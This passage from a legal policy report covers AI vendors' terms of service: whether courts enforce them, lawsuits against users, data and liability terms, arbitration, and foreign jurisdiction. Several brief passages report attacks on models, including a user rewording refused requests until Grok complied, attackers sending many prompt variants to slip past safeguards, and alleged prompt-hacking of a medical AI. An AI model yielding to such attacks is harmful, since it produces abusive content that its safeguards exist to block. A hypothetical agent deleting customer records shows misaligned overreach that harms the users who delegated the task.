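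A vendor has a stronger claim when a customer has promised to pay money. Courts rarely find such promises preempted, so the vendor could sue with more confidence for unpaid fees, and probably for the indemnities in its commercial terms. An injunction could also be useful against someone who keeps returning under false names, because a court can punish people who disobey its orders, while the vendor alone can only close each new account.

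Vendors also have reasons to avoid setting a precedent. They train their models on text from billions of web pages, and many website owners now forbid this in their own terms. If Anthropic won a ruling that such terms are enforceable, website owners could cite it against Anthropic. If Anthropic lost, the ruling would help companies that want to train on Claude's answers. A judge might also have little sympathy for a company that sues others for copying while defending its own copying as fair use.

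Vendors have already benefited from preemption. In December 2025, a New York court confirmed in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that the Copyright Act displaces claims that a vendor unjustly enriched itself by training on a publisher's work (Sookman 2025). The court also considered section 1201 claims about robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask bots to stay away. OpenAI therefore has good reason to want the law on preemption and section 1201 to stay as Henderson and Lemley describe it.

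Social media companies have different interests because they own large stores of data that others want. This may partly explain why Musk's companies have been more willing to sue. X brought the case against Bright Data, and xAI has now sued its own users.

### Suits against users

AI companies had started to sue over misuse shortly before Henderson and Lemley's article appeared. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft accuses the group of altering its AI services and reselling access to people who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, which it says its terms of use prohibit. The case is only a partial exception to what Henderson and Lemley found, because the claims that Tech Monitor lists under Virginia law are trespass to chattels and interference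 with contracts, and because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models rather than its own.

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' questions, brought a case closer to a typical suit under terms of service. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of spending months trying to compromise the system, and claimed breach of contract as well as violations of the CFAA, the DMCA and trade secret law. Pathway replied that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites. OpenEvidence made similar allegations that June against two other competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health.

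At least two of these three suits ended without a ruling on the terms. OpenEvidence dropped the first after Doximity bought Pathway, but planned to continue those allegations in its case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled with Veracity Health a week later (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case and accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition" (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025). Whether or not that accusation is true, a company can use such a suit to pressure a competitor without winning it.

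The clearest break with the 2025 finding came in July 2026, when xAI sued a Grok user in federal court in Texas. xAI alleges that he broke its terms by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Police in South Carolina had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, calls it one of the first such cases by an AI company against a user. xAI is seeking damages and a permanent ban from its platform, the two remedies Henderson and Lemley had looked for.

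The complaint alleges that the man kept rewording requests Grok had refused until he got what he wanted, and that he opened several accounts under false names. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) points out that this version of events puts the blame on the user while xAI is defending itself elsewhere against claims that it is responsible for Grok's output. That gives xAI a reason to sue even if it never collects any money.

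If xAI wins, other vendors might not learn much about whether courts would enforce their own terms. The rule xAI wants to enforce is about as unlike a private copyright as a usage policy can be, and it prohibits conduct that is already a crime. A judge could enforce it without deciding whether a vendor can stop a university from training a chatbot.

xAI's earlier suit is more troubling for affected people. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexual deepfakes that Grok had made of her at other users' request. xAI sued her in Texas the same day for breaking a clause in its terms that requires users to bring their disputes there, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. KTVZ puts the claim at $75,000. Federal courts generally hear contract disputes between people from different states only above that amount,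 so the figure may say little about xAI's actual loss.

Fortune (2026) reports that St. Clair argues the terms don't apply because her complaint is about images that others made of her, not her own use of the platform. By April she had asked the Texas court to dismiss what she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). If xAI's argument succeeds, having an account could limit where people may sue over what strangers do to them with the company's model. An affected person would then be bound by the vendor's terms but unable to enforce the rules in them that protect her.

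Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have sued anyone over distillation, not even the Chinese companies they have accused of it. Gizmodo notes that Anthropic didn't accuse those companies of anything definitively illegal and instead called for a coordinated response from government and industry. Collecting damages from a company in China would be difficult, so the lack of a lawsuit doesn't prove that Anthropic doubts a court would enforce its terms.

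### How terms work without a court

The sceptics' case is strongest for open-weight models and for people who never dealt with the vendor. It is weaker for paying customers, because a vendor can easily get their agreement, many courts still follow *ProCD*, and most rules in a usage policy aren't about copying. Henderson and Lemley concede that some narrow rules on harmful use may hold up in court. They also accept that companies may follow doubtful terms to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win.

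People often obey contracts for other reasons too. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. Some AI researchers have called training on another company's output "stealing". One news report alleged that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on data from GPT-4, which Google denied. This sense of obligation can discourage useful work as well as harmful work. Henderson and Lemley also say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, including against researchers whose results the companies disliked.

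Above all, a vendor that hosts its own model can refuse service without going to court. Anthropic can suspend the Karachi firm without proving that it suffered a loss or that copyright law doesn't override the relevant term. So the firm has a strong reason to obey a ban on training other models, even if a California court might refuse to enforce it. To challenge a suspension, the firm would have to sue Anthropic, and its chances would depend on what Anthropic promised in return for the firm's fees.

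## What vendors promise users about data, liability and redress

Where no privacy statute applies, customers can usually hold a vendor only to what it promised them in the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic promise much less to people with personal accounts than to businesses, and paying for a personal account makes little difference. Loyal Agents, a project to make AI agents owe their users duties of loyalty, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four made users bear the risk of relying on the model, on both free and paid plans.

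### Data in personal accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models on personal chats by default. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside Europe, the company may use chats to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, and users must opt out if they don't want it to train on them. Anthropic says in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it uses chats to improve Claude "if you choose to allow us to", which is easier to misread as requiring users to opt in. Under its consumer terms, it may train on chats unless the user opts out in the account settings.

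Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training.

When users opt out of training, Anthropic still trains on conversations they rate, for example with a thumbs up, and on conversations its systems flag for safety review. If a nurse's question about fatal doses triggered a flag, Anthropic could train on that chat even though she had opted out.

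It can be hard to tell which of these promises are part of the contract. OpenAI tells users that its privacy policy is important but "does not form part of these Terms". The terms contain no retention period and no promise to warn users before giving their chats to a government. A user in Pakistan who wanted to sue over retention or disclosure without warning would struggle to find a clause that OpenAI had broken. A regulator elsewhere, however, might act against a company that ignored its own privacy policy.

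Anthropic changed its privacy policy for personal accounts in July 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, reports that Anthropic may now give chats to law enforcement on its own "good faith belief", without a court order. The website attributes this claim to other reviews of the policy, so its report is weak evidence. In its summary of the changes, Anthropic mentions only "added clarity" about when it may share data with third parties.

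Anthropic may also now ask individual users to prove their age or identity, which PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* describes as biometric verification. A user in a country with no privacy statute would have little more than the company's word that it will protect their biometric data. Anthropic promises these users that it won't sell their data.

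The rules for personal accounts can also affect people who don't have one. Suppose a loan officer in Lahore pastes an applicant's bank statement into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI may train on the statement unless the officer has opted out, and the applicant has no control over that setting. OpenAI's terms bar individual users from using output about a person to make decisions on things like credit, jobs or housing. The officer would break that rule by using the answer to decide on the loan, but OpenAI would already have the statement.

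### What businesses get

OpenAI reverses the default for business customers. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may use their content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content to improve its products unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI also promises to follow its published security measures, and customers can ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on them.

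If the law compels OpenAI to disclose a business customer's confidential information, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, where the law allows. A customer who gets that notice can at least try to challenge the demand in court.

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same 30-day deletion rule, limit on liability and protection against intellectual property claims for the January 2026 version of the agreement. The contract also includes the data processing agreement that took effect at the same time. Customers in Pakistan sign that agreement with OpenAI's American company (OpenAI, 2025).

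| | Personal accounts, free or paid | Business and API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | OpenAI and Anthropic: yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI: only if the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic: its consumer training rules don't apply |
| Retention | OpenAI: no period in the terms. Anthropic: 30 days, or five years with training on | OpenAI: deletes content within 30 days of the contract ending, with exceptions. Anthropic: eligible customers can arrange for it to keep nothing |
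| Data processing agreement | None | Part of the contract |
| Notice before disclosure to a government | None in either company's terms | OpenAI: reasonable efforts, where the law allows |
| Guarantee of quality | None | OpenAI: the service will largely match its documentation |
| Copyright claims over output | No protection | OpenAI: covers API and Enterprise customers. Anthropic: covers paying customers |

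Most of these are promises to the customer, so they protect the loan applicant only indirectly. If the Karachi firm built its app on OpenAI's API, OpenAI couldn't train on her bank statement without the firm's agreement. But the firm could agree without asking her, unless local law or its contract with the lender prevented it.

### How much a vendor pays when something goes wrong

Vendors first limit what they can be blamed for. They provide their consumer products "as is", meaning they make no promise about quality. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, or that what users type "will be secure or not lost or altered". Someone whose chats leaked would therefore find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken its contract.

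A liability cap then limits what the user could recover. The table gives the caps in four vendors' consumer terms. The figures for Google and xAI (now SpaceXSI) are those Loyal Agents recorded in April 2026. Each cap is the higher of the amounts listed. The last two columns show the cap for someone who has paid $20 a month for exactly a year and for someone with a free account.

| Vendor | Cap | After a year at $20 a month | Free account |
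|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments or $100 | $240 | $100 |
| Anthropic | Six months' payments or $100 | $120 | $100 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200 | $240 | $200 |
| xAI | Fees paid or $100 | Up to $240 | $100 |

Suppose a teacher in Lahore pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and has told it about a medical condition. OpenAI leaks her chats, her school dismisses her, and she loses $5,000 in wages. Even if she proved the leak was OpenAI's fault, the liability cap would limit her to $240, less than 5% of her loss. She might get nothing, because OpenAI also excludes indirect losses and could argue that wages lost through an employer's decision are indirect.

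The teacher would be worse off with Anthropic. Its cap would be $120, and its terms exclude liability for direct as well as indirect losses. Read literally, the terms mean Anthropic owes her nothing, and the cap matters only if the law doesn't allow such a broad exclusion. Both companies accept that local law may override these clauses, but they don't list the countries where it does. She would need a lawyer to find out, and that could easily cost more than $240.

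Businesses also face a cap, but it is usually higher because they pay more. OpenAI limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with no $100 minimum, so a firm that spends $500 a month could recover up to $6,000. Under the May 2025 agreement, the firm could count indirect losses towards that amount if OpenAI had failed to follow its security measures. The cap doesn't apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent. OpenAI's consumer terms have neither exception.

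The caps don't bind the loan applicant, because she never agreed to them. If a vendor leaked her bank statement, she could in principle sue for her whole loss under general negligence law. Having no contract could leave her better off than the teacher in this respect, although she would have to prove her case without a contractual promise to rely on.

### What users may have to pay the vendor

Anthropic's liability cap protects only Anthropic. Its consumer terms also require individual users to cover its losses, including lawyers' fees, from claims related to their use of Claude. This indemnity has no upper limit and covers alleged as well as proven breaches of the terms. If a blogger in Lahore published an article written with Claude and a politician sued Anthropic for defamation, Anthropic could try to recover its legal costs from the blogger. If Anthropic had caused the problem, the blogger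 could recover at most $120 from the company.

OpenAI is more generous here, because it requires only businesses and other organisations to indemnify it. Anthropic could presumably do the same without much financial risk, because few individuals could pay the costs of a large lawsuit.

### Copyright protection for businesses

Some vendors also indemnify their customers. A company that publishes a model's output might be sued by someone who claims that the output copies their work. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, OpenAI agrees to cover such claims for customers who use its API, ChatGPT Enterprise, or the education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, a separate plan, so customers on that plan may not be covered. Under the May 2025 agreement, this indemnity wasn't subject to the liability cap.

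The indemnity has six exclusions. It doesn't apply if:

- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe
- they turned off or ignored OpenAI's filters, citations or safety features
- they modified the output or combined it with another company's products
- they had no right to use the material they put into the model
- the claim is about a trademark that they used in business
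- the output came from a third party's content.

The exclusion for modified output could matter most, because companies usually edit a model's text before they publish it, and programmers usually combine generated code with other software. A strict reading would leave much ordinary work without protection. OpenAI also excludes beta products and a tool that creates synthetic voices from a written description.

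### How the terms compare across vendors

Vendors' early terms offered users even less. In *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) examined 13 services between January and March 2023. The services generated text, images, audio or video, and some came from companies outside the United States and Europe, such as Baidu in China and Naver in South Korea. The researchers read each service's terms, privacy policy and sometimes its community guidelines, concentrating on copyright, privacy and disputes.

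Users owned the output in almost every case, but four services, including Midjourney, took a broad licence to use it. Users were also responsible if the output infringed copyright. Edwards and colleagues write that this was true of every service, but their table records it for only 10 of the 13 and lists no answer for Google's Bard, Naver's CLOVA Studio and the translation service DeepL.

Edwards and colleagues call this pattern the "platformisation paradigm". Social media companies have long presented themselves as neutral intermediaries that carry other people's posts and shouldn't have to answer for them. They argue that AI vendors were trying to claim the same position. The comparison describes the contracts well, but it also shows that they are odd, because ChatGPT, unlike Facebook, writes the content its users have to take responsibility for.

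The study is now mainly of historical interest. Edwards and colleagues describe it as a pilot with qualitative results, and vendors kept changing their terms during the research. OpenAI has since taken back some of the risk from large customers by indemnifying them against copyright claims, so the study's thesis now fits consumer terms much better than business terms.

*Terms of (Ab)Use*, a project by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, examines whether the consumer terms for Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude are transparent and fair. The researchers followed the links on each service's website and included other documents only if the vendor clearly made them part of the terms. They then worked through a long list of questions about what people put into the model, what comes out, and which law applies.

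The documents were sometimes hard to find. The "terms" link for Microsoft's Copilot led to a promotional page, and a second link on that page led back to it. The researchers eventually found Copilot's terms of use through a web search. They counted Anthropic's privacy policy as part of its contract but left out OpenAI's, because OpenAI expressly excludes it. One limitation for readers outside Europe is that they used OpenAI's European terms, which differ from those that apply in Pakistan.

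Among other things, the lab asks whether a vendor promises any measurable level of quality, such as accuracy or the share of time the service is available. A warning that the model makes mistakes doesn't count unless the vendor says roughly how often. Neither OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe nor Anthropic's consumer terms would pass that test.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), the newest of these studies, looks at programming tools, which increasingly act on their own. Two researchers independently read 14 policy documents, as they stood in February 2026, for nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit, and products from OpenAI and Anthropic. They sorted the clauses by whether they covered ownership, responsibility and liability, data, or automated use.

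Treude found, as Edwards and colleagues did, that users generally get both the rights to the code and the responsibility for it. The vendors differed more on other points. Replit, for instance, may train models on content in users' public apps, while JetBrains separates users' own data from anonymous usage statistics. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains all require indemnities from users. Treude mentions Anthropic's liability cap alongside these but not its indemnity, which is at least as broad.

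Treude mainly objects that the terms treat all of an agent's actions as the user's own. That seems fair when a programmer accepts one suggested line of code, but it also makes the programmer responsible when an agent asked to tidy up a database deletes the customer records, even though the agent chose the steps. Anthropic makes users responsible for all "Actions", including changes to software and interactions with other systems. OpenAI's November 2026 terms do the same, and also make users responsible for purchases an agent makes on their behalf and require them to supervise it appropriately.

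Treude calls the findings preliminary. The documents for OpenAI and Anthropic included their consumer terms but not their main business agreements, which many professional programmers work under. The only document for Amazon's tool was a service level agreement from 2023. Even so, OpenAI's later rules for agents fit the pattern closely.

### Why vendors limit their promises

Vendors have some good reasons for these terms. The user often knows much better than the vendor how much damage a mistake could do. A company that makes brake pads knows what they are for, but OpenAI can't tell whether someone will use an answer in a school essay or a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic also warn users that their models make mistakes and tell them to check the output.

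Limits on liability also affect price. Anthropic says in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service on those terms without the limits. If one in every thousand subscribers won $100,000 in damages each year, the vendor would owe $100 per subscriber, or over 40% of a $240 annual subscription. Free users would pay nothing toward damages. Without limits, vendors would probably charge more or refuse to answer risky questions, including useful ones about medicine or law.

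These arguments are much weaker for data leaks. The vendor controls its own security, and the teacher in Lahore can't check it, whatever she uses ChatGPT for. OpenAI's business agreement partly reflects this by treating security failures more strictly than other breaches. A low price also doesn't explain why the minimum cap is $100 at one company and $200 at another, or why Anthropic counts six months of payments and OpenAI counts 12.

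Vendors can also point out that business customers are free to negotiate. A 2026 dispute over data retention shows that this can work. Some of Anthropic's customers had zero data retention agreements, under which it didn't keep their prompts or Claude's answers. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep even these customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. The existing agreements still applied to older models.

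Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Staff could read a conversation only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and a log that reviewers couldn't alter would record each access.

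Twelve weeks later, Anthropic announced a different system developed with more than 100 customers in industries such as banking and healthcare. In the meantime, it restored zero retention on the new models for eligible customers (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026)). The system entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypt it with their own keys and pay for the storage. Automated systems look for misuse, but neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

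These customers got stronger privacy because Anthropic wanted their business. Someone who pays $20 a month has no comparable influence, and individual users tend to get better terms only where legislation requires them. In Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan, the law lets people cancel a new subscription within seven days, so Anthropic's consumer terms include instructions for cancelling and getting a refund. Subscribers in Pakistan can cancel too, but the terms don't entitle them to a refund unless local law requires it.

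## Where a user in another country can bring a claim

The teacher in Lahore whose chats leaked would also need somewhere to bring her claim, and vendors use their terms to try to control where that is. A governing-law clause specifies which law applies to the contract, and a forum clause specifies which courts hear disputes about it. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the arbitrator's ruling, called an award, is usually final. A class-action waiver stops users from suing as a group.

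### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI has separate consumer terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The table shows its terms for users everywhere else, including those in Pakistan. The Anthropic column shows that company's consumer terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company the user contracts with | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company | Anthropic, PBC |
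| Governing law | California | California |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, with San Francisco courts for most other claims | State or federal courts in San Francisco |
| Group claims | Banned | No ban |
| Way out | Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account | None |

Anthropic contracts with business customers through an Irish company in the same European countries and through Anthropic, PBC everywhere else. A German firm can therefore sue a company inside the EU, while the Karachi firm's contract is with an American company. xAI's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas, as Ashley St. Clair found.

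Before starting an arbitration, an OpenAI user must try to settle the dispute informally for 60 days. The case then goes to National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), an American company, and to a single arbitrator who is either a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California. The hearing is by video if possible. If the arbitrator wants an in-person hearing, it normally takes place in the user's home county or somewhere both sides agree on.

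Users may take individual claims to a small claims court instead of arbitration. That exception doesn't name a country, but the terms elsewhere send claims to San Francisco, so the teacher couldn't count on using a court in Lahore. Either side can go straight to court for an order to stop abuse of the service, which mostly helps OpenAI. The opt-out covers only arbitration, so the ban on group claims seems to apply even to users who opt out.

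Anthropic goes further on governing law by having users "waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". On a literal reading, the teacher has given up any claims under Pakistani law. California law applies instead, but the state's main privacy act protects only California residents.

### What a claim would cost

The teacher lost $5,000 in wages, but the liability caps limit her to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. OpenAI's terms don't state the arbitration fee, which depends on NAM's schedule. If a California lawyer charges $400 an hour, one hour would cost more than she could win.

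Anthropic's users have to go to San Francisco to bring a claim, and the cheapest option there is small claims court. California charges $30 to file a claim of up to $1,500 in that court and generally doesn't allow lawyers. If a user from another country pays $75 to have the papers delivered to Anthropic and $1,800 for a flight and a few nights in a hotel, the claim costs her $1,905 in total.

| Route | Cost to the teacher | Most she could recover |
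|---|---|---|
| Arbitration against OpenAI, with five hours of a lawyer's time | $2,000 plus NAM's fee | $240 |
| Arbitration against OpenAI by video, without a lawyer | NAM's fee | $240 |
| Small claims suit against Anthropic, in person | $1,905 | $120 |
| Small claims suit against Anthropic, if the court lets her appear by video | $105 | $120 |

A user who wins can usually recover the filing and delivery costs, but probably not the cost of the flight. The cap on damages is a bigger obstacle than the distance. If a judge ignored the cap and could award the full $5,000, the trip would be worth the money if she had at least about a 40% chance of winning. With the cap at $120, it wouldn't be worth it even if she were certain to win.

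People with small claims normally sue together. If a leak affected 100,000 subscribers and OpenAI owed each $240, the total would be $24 million, and a law firm might take the case for a share of the winnings. OpenAI's terms prohibit users from suing together. When the same lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, NAM handles them in batches of up to 50, but a full batch of $240 claims would be worth only $12,000.

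US courts would probably enforce the waiver. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule against many such waivers. Anthropic's consumer terms have no such waiver, so 100,000 of its subscribers could in principle bring a $12 million class action in San Francisco. These terms are worse for the teacher if she sues alone, but they could be better after a large leak.

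### When local courts disregard the clauses

A court in another country doesn't have to accept a vendor's terms on where and how users can bring claims. Some legislatures have banned some of these terms in consumer contracts. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act, for example, prohibits clauses that force consumers into arbitration or keep them out of class actions.

Without such a statute, a judge can still refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, roughly meaning that the stronger party used its position to get a very unfair deal. A judge can also refuse if the clause conflicts with public policy, the basic values of the local legal system. Woods would like American judges to use the public policy doctrine against platform terms, although contract scholars have long distrusted it as unruly. He thinks no single user has the incentive or the legal standing to sue on behalf of a whole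 society, so he suggests that state attorneys general bring these cases.

Two decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada show how far judges can go in refusing to enforce terms that send disputes abroad. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), Deborah Douez of British Columbia sought to bring a class action under the province's Privacy Act, alleging that Facebook had used her name and picture in advertisements without her consent. Facebook argued that its terms required disputes to be heard in California.

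Canadian courts normally enforce a valid forum clause unless the plaintiff shows "strong cause" not to. The court refused to enforce Facebook's clause by four votes to three. Three of the four judges in the majority found strong cause, mainly because Douez had no real power to bargain with Facebook and because privacy rights have a nearly constitutional status in Canada. They added that a local court was better placed to interpret a local statute, and that Facebook could send its records to British Columbia more easily than Douez could travel to California. The fourth, Justice Rosalie Abella, thought the clause was invalid from the start. The three dissenters thought the clause was clear and saw no good reason to release Douez from it.

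In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Ontario, argued that its drivers were employees. His contract required him to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 in upfront fees, which was most or all of what a full-time driver earned in a year. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, by eight votes to one, to enforce the clause. The majority found it unconscionable because Heller couldn't negotiate it and no driver could realistically afford to use it. Justice Russell Brown agreed with the result but relied on public policy, since the clause in effect denied Heller any way to enforce his rights.

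The teacher could use *Heller* more easily than *Douez*. Pakistan has no privacy statute for its courts to interpret, so one of the main reasons for keeping Douez's case in Canada wouldn't apply. *Heller* relied on unconscionability, which doesn't depend on a privacy law. Canadian rulings don't bind Pakistani judges, but lawyers there could cite them as persuasive.

OpenAI's clause would be harder to attack than Uber's because it offers a video hearing and lets users opt out. The teacher's best argument would be that the clause and the $240 cap together leave her with no claim worth bringing. Anthropic's clause looks more vulnerable because it requires someone in Lahore to sue in San Francisco and give up Pakistani law. Either company could reply that she was free to choose another chatbot, whereas Douez had less choice of social networks. But if she switched from Claude to ChatGPT, she would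 only be taking her claim to an American arbitrator instead of a San Francisco court.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan judges have relied on their constitution instead. In December 2022 two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Nairobi over posts from the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare. According to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Facebook users had accused the professor of links to Tigrayan rebels, and three weeks after the first such post a group of men followed him home and shot him. The petitioners argue that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts and that Meta failed to remove them. They want better moderation and a fund for victims, according to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

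In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to dismiss the case. The company argued that it had no staff in Kenya, that the country's constitution didn't apply to events in Ethiopia, and that this was a contract dispute because Facebook's users accept terms that send their claims to courts in California. The petitioners replied that they weren't suing over a breach of the terms, and that contract law couldn't provide the remedies they wanted.

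In April 2025 Justice L. N. Mugambi refused to dismiss the case and referred it to a bench of at least three judges. He reasoned that content moderators in Kenya may have acted, or failed to act, in ways that affected human rights elsewhere, and that the constitution gives the High Court power to decide such questions. He didn't decide whether the forum clause was valid, so the ruling shows only that a court can treat a claim as constitutional without addressing the contract.

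The *Meareg* case also avoids the problem of standing that worries Woods. Kenya's constitution lets people sue over rights on behalf of others or in the public interest, as the Katiba Institute is doing. It also binds private parties, not just the state. Many constitutions mainly restrict the government, and it is much less clear that a Pakistani court would apply the right to privacy in Article 14 to a foreign company.

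In two other cases, former content moderators are suing Meta and Sama, the outsourcing company that employed them in Nairobi. In May 2022, Daniel Motaung sued over working conditions, and in March 2023, more than 180 others sued over their dismissal. These are employment claims, so Facebook's user terms don't apply, but Meta again argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company.

The labour court disagreed both times. In Motaung's case, the court accepted that Meta offers its products in Kenya for profit and earns advertising revenue there. In the later case, as Nothias explains, the court treated Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did their work on Facebook's own software. Meta lost its appeal in September 2024 (Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*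 reports that the labour judge refused to pause the moderators' case while Meta tried to take the question to Kenya's Supreme Court.

These rulings were about whether the cases could go ahead. No Kenyan court appears to have decided yet whether Meta owes anyone compensation. The labour court was due to rule in both moderator cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decision (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In *Meareg*, the High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November. Five days later, campaigners were still calling for compensation for the moderators (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

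Kenya's government may not welcome a ruling against Meta. Gathimba argues that the country wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken the company's side. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to the president.

A court in Pakistan would have fewer grounds for jurisdiction over an AI vendor with no staff or contractors there than the judge in *Meareg* had over Meta. The reasoning in Motaung's case would help the teacher more, because OpenAI also sells a product to the local public for profit. The loan applicant never accepted a vendor's terms, so no forum clause prevents her from suing in Lahore.

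There doesn't seem to be a prominent case of a user or an affected person suing an AI vendor in a country with neither an AI law nor a privacy law, apart from the United States, though a case in a local trial court could easily go unnoticed. A suit in India comes fairly close. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training on its articles, when India had passed a data protection act but hadn't brought it into force. OpenAI objected that it had no office or servers in India, much as Meta had argued in Kenya. But unlike the loan applicant, ANI is a company with a copyright claim and can afford a long case.

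### Collecting the money

Suppose a judge in Lahore sets aside both the forum clause and the cap and orders OpenAI to pay the teacher $5,000. The court can seize money in Pakistan if OpenAI has an office or a bank account there. Otherwise, the judgment may be worth little unless OpenAI chooses to pay.

A state can also put pressure on a foreign company by blocking its service or seizing its money. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, which had closed its Brazilian office and was defying court orders. The court also took about $3.3 million for unpaid fines from the accounts of X and Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X complied within weeks. But this was a national dispute before the country's highest court, and a judge is unlikely to block ChatGPT to enforce one teacher's claim for lost wages.

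The teacher could also ask a California court to recognise her judgment, which would let her collect without arguing the whole case again. California recognises most final foreign judgments for money, unless the losing side proves that an exception applies. A court must refuse if, for example, the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. It may refuse if the foreign case went against an agreement to settle the dispute somewhere else. OpenAI could therefore rely on its arbitration clause again in California, even if a judge in Lahore had already rejected it.

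Other judgments would be harder to enforce. If a chatbot falsely called someone in Lahore a thief and a local court awarded damages, a 2010 federal law would generally stop American courts from recognising the judgment unless it met American free-speech standards. California's statute on recognising foreign judgments covers only those that award money. If the Kenyan judges order Meta to change how Facebook handles hateful posts, the petitioners can't use that statute to enforce the order.

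Arbitral awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. Under the New York Convention of 1958, more than 170 countries, including Pakistan and the United States, have agreed to enforce awards made in one another's territory. Courts can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a lack of proper notice, or a conflict with public policy.

The Convention mostly helps vendors. It also requires courts to send a dispute to arbitration if the parties agreed to arbitrate, unless the agreement is void or unworkable. If the teacher sued in Lahore, OpenAI could ask the judge to send her to NAM, and she would need an argument like Heller's to stay in court. If she won in arbitration, she would be collecting from an American company in the United States and would have little need for a treaty on foreign awards. The Convention would be more useful to OpenAI if it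 won an award against a business in Pakistan, because it could ask a Pakistani court to enforce it.

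## How public law can back a vendor's terms

A public authority is better placed than the teacher in Lahore to challenge a vendor. It needs no contract with the vendor, the liability cap and the arbitration clause don't bind it, and it has its own staff to do the work. Even without an AI or privacy statute, a state can give an authority some control over vendors' terms by letting it punish broken promises, dictate part of a licence, or attach conditions to what it buys.

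### Deception law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no comprehensive privacy statute to enforce, so it relies largely on section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 45 (2018)), which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", to hold companies to their privacy promises.

Under a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

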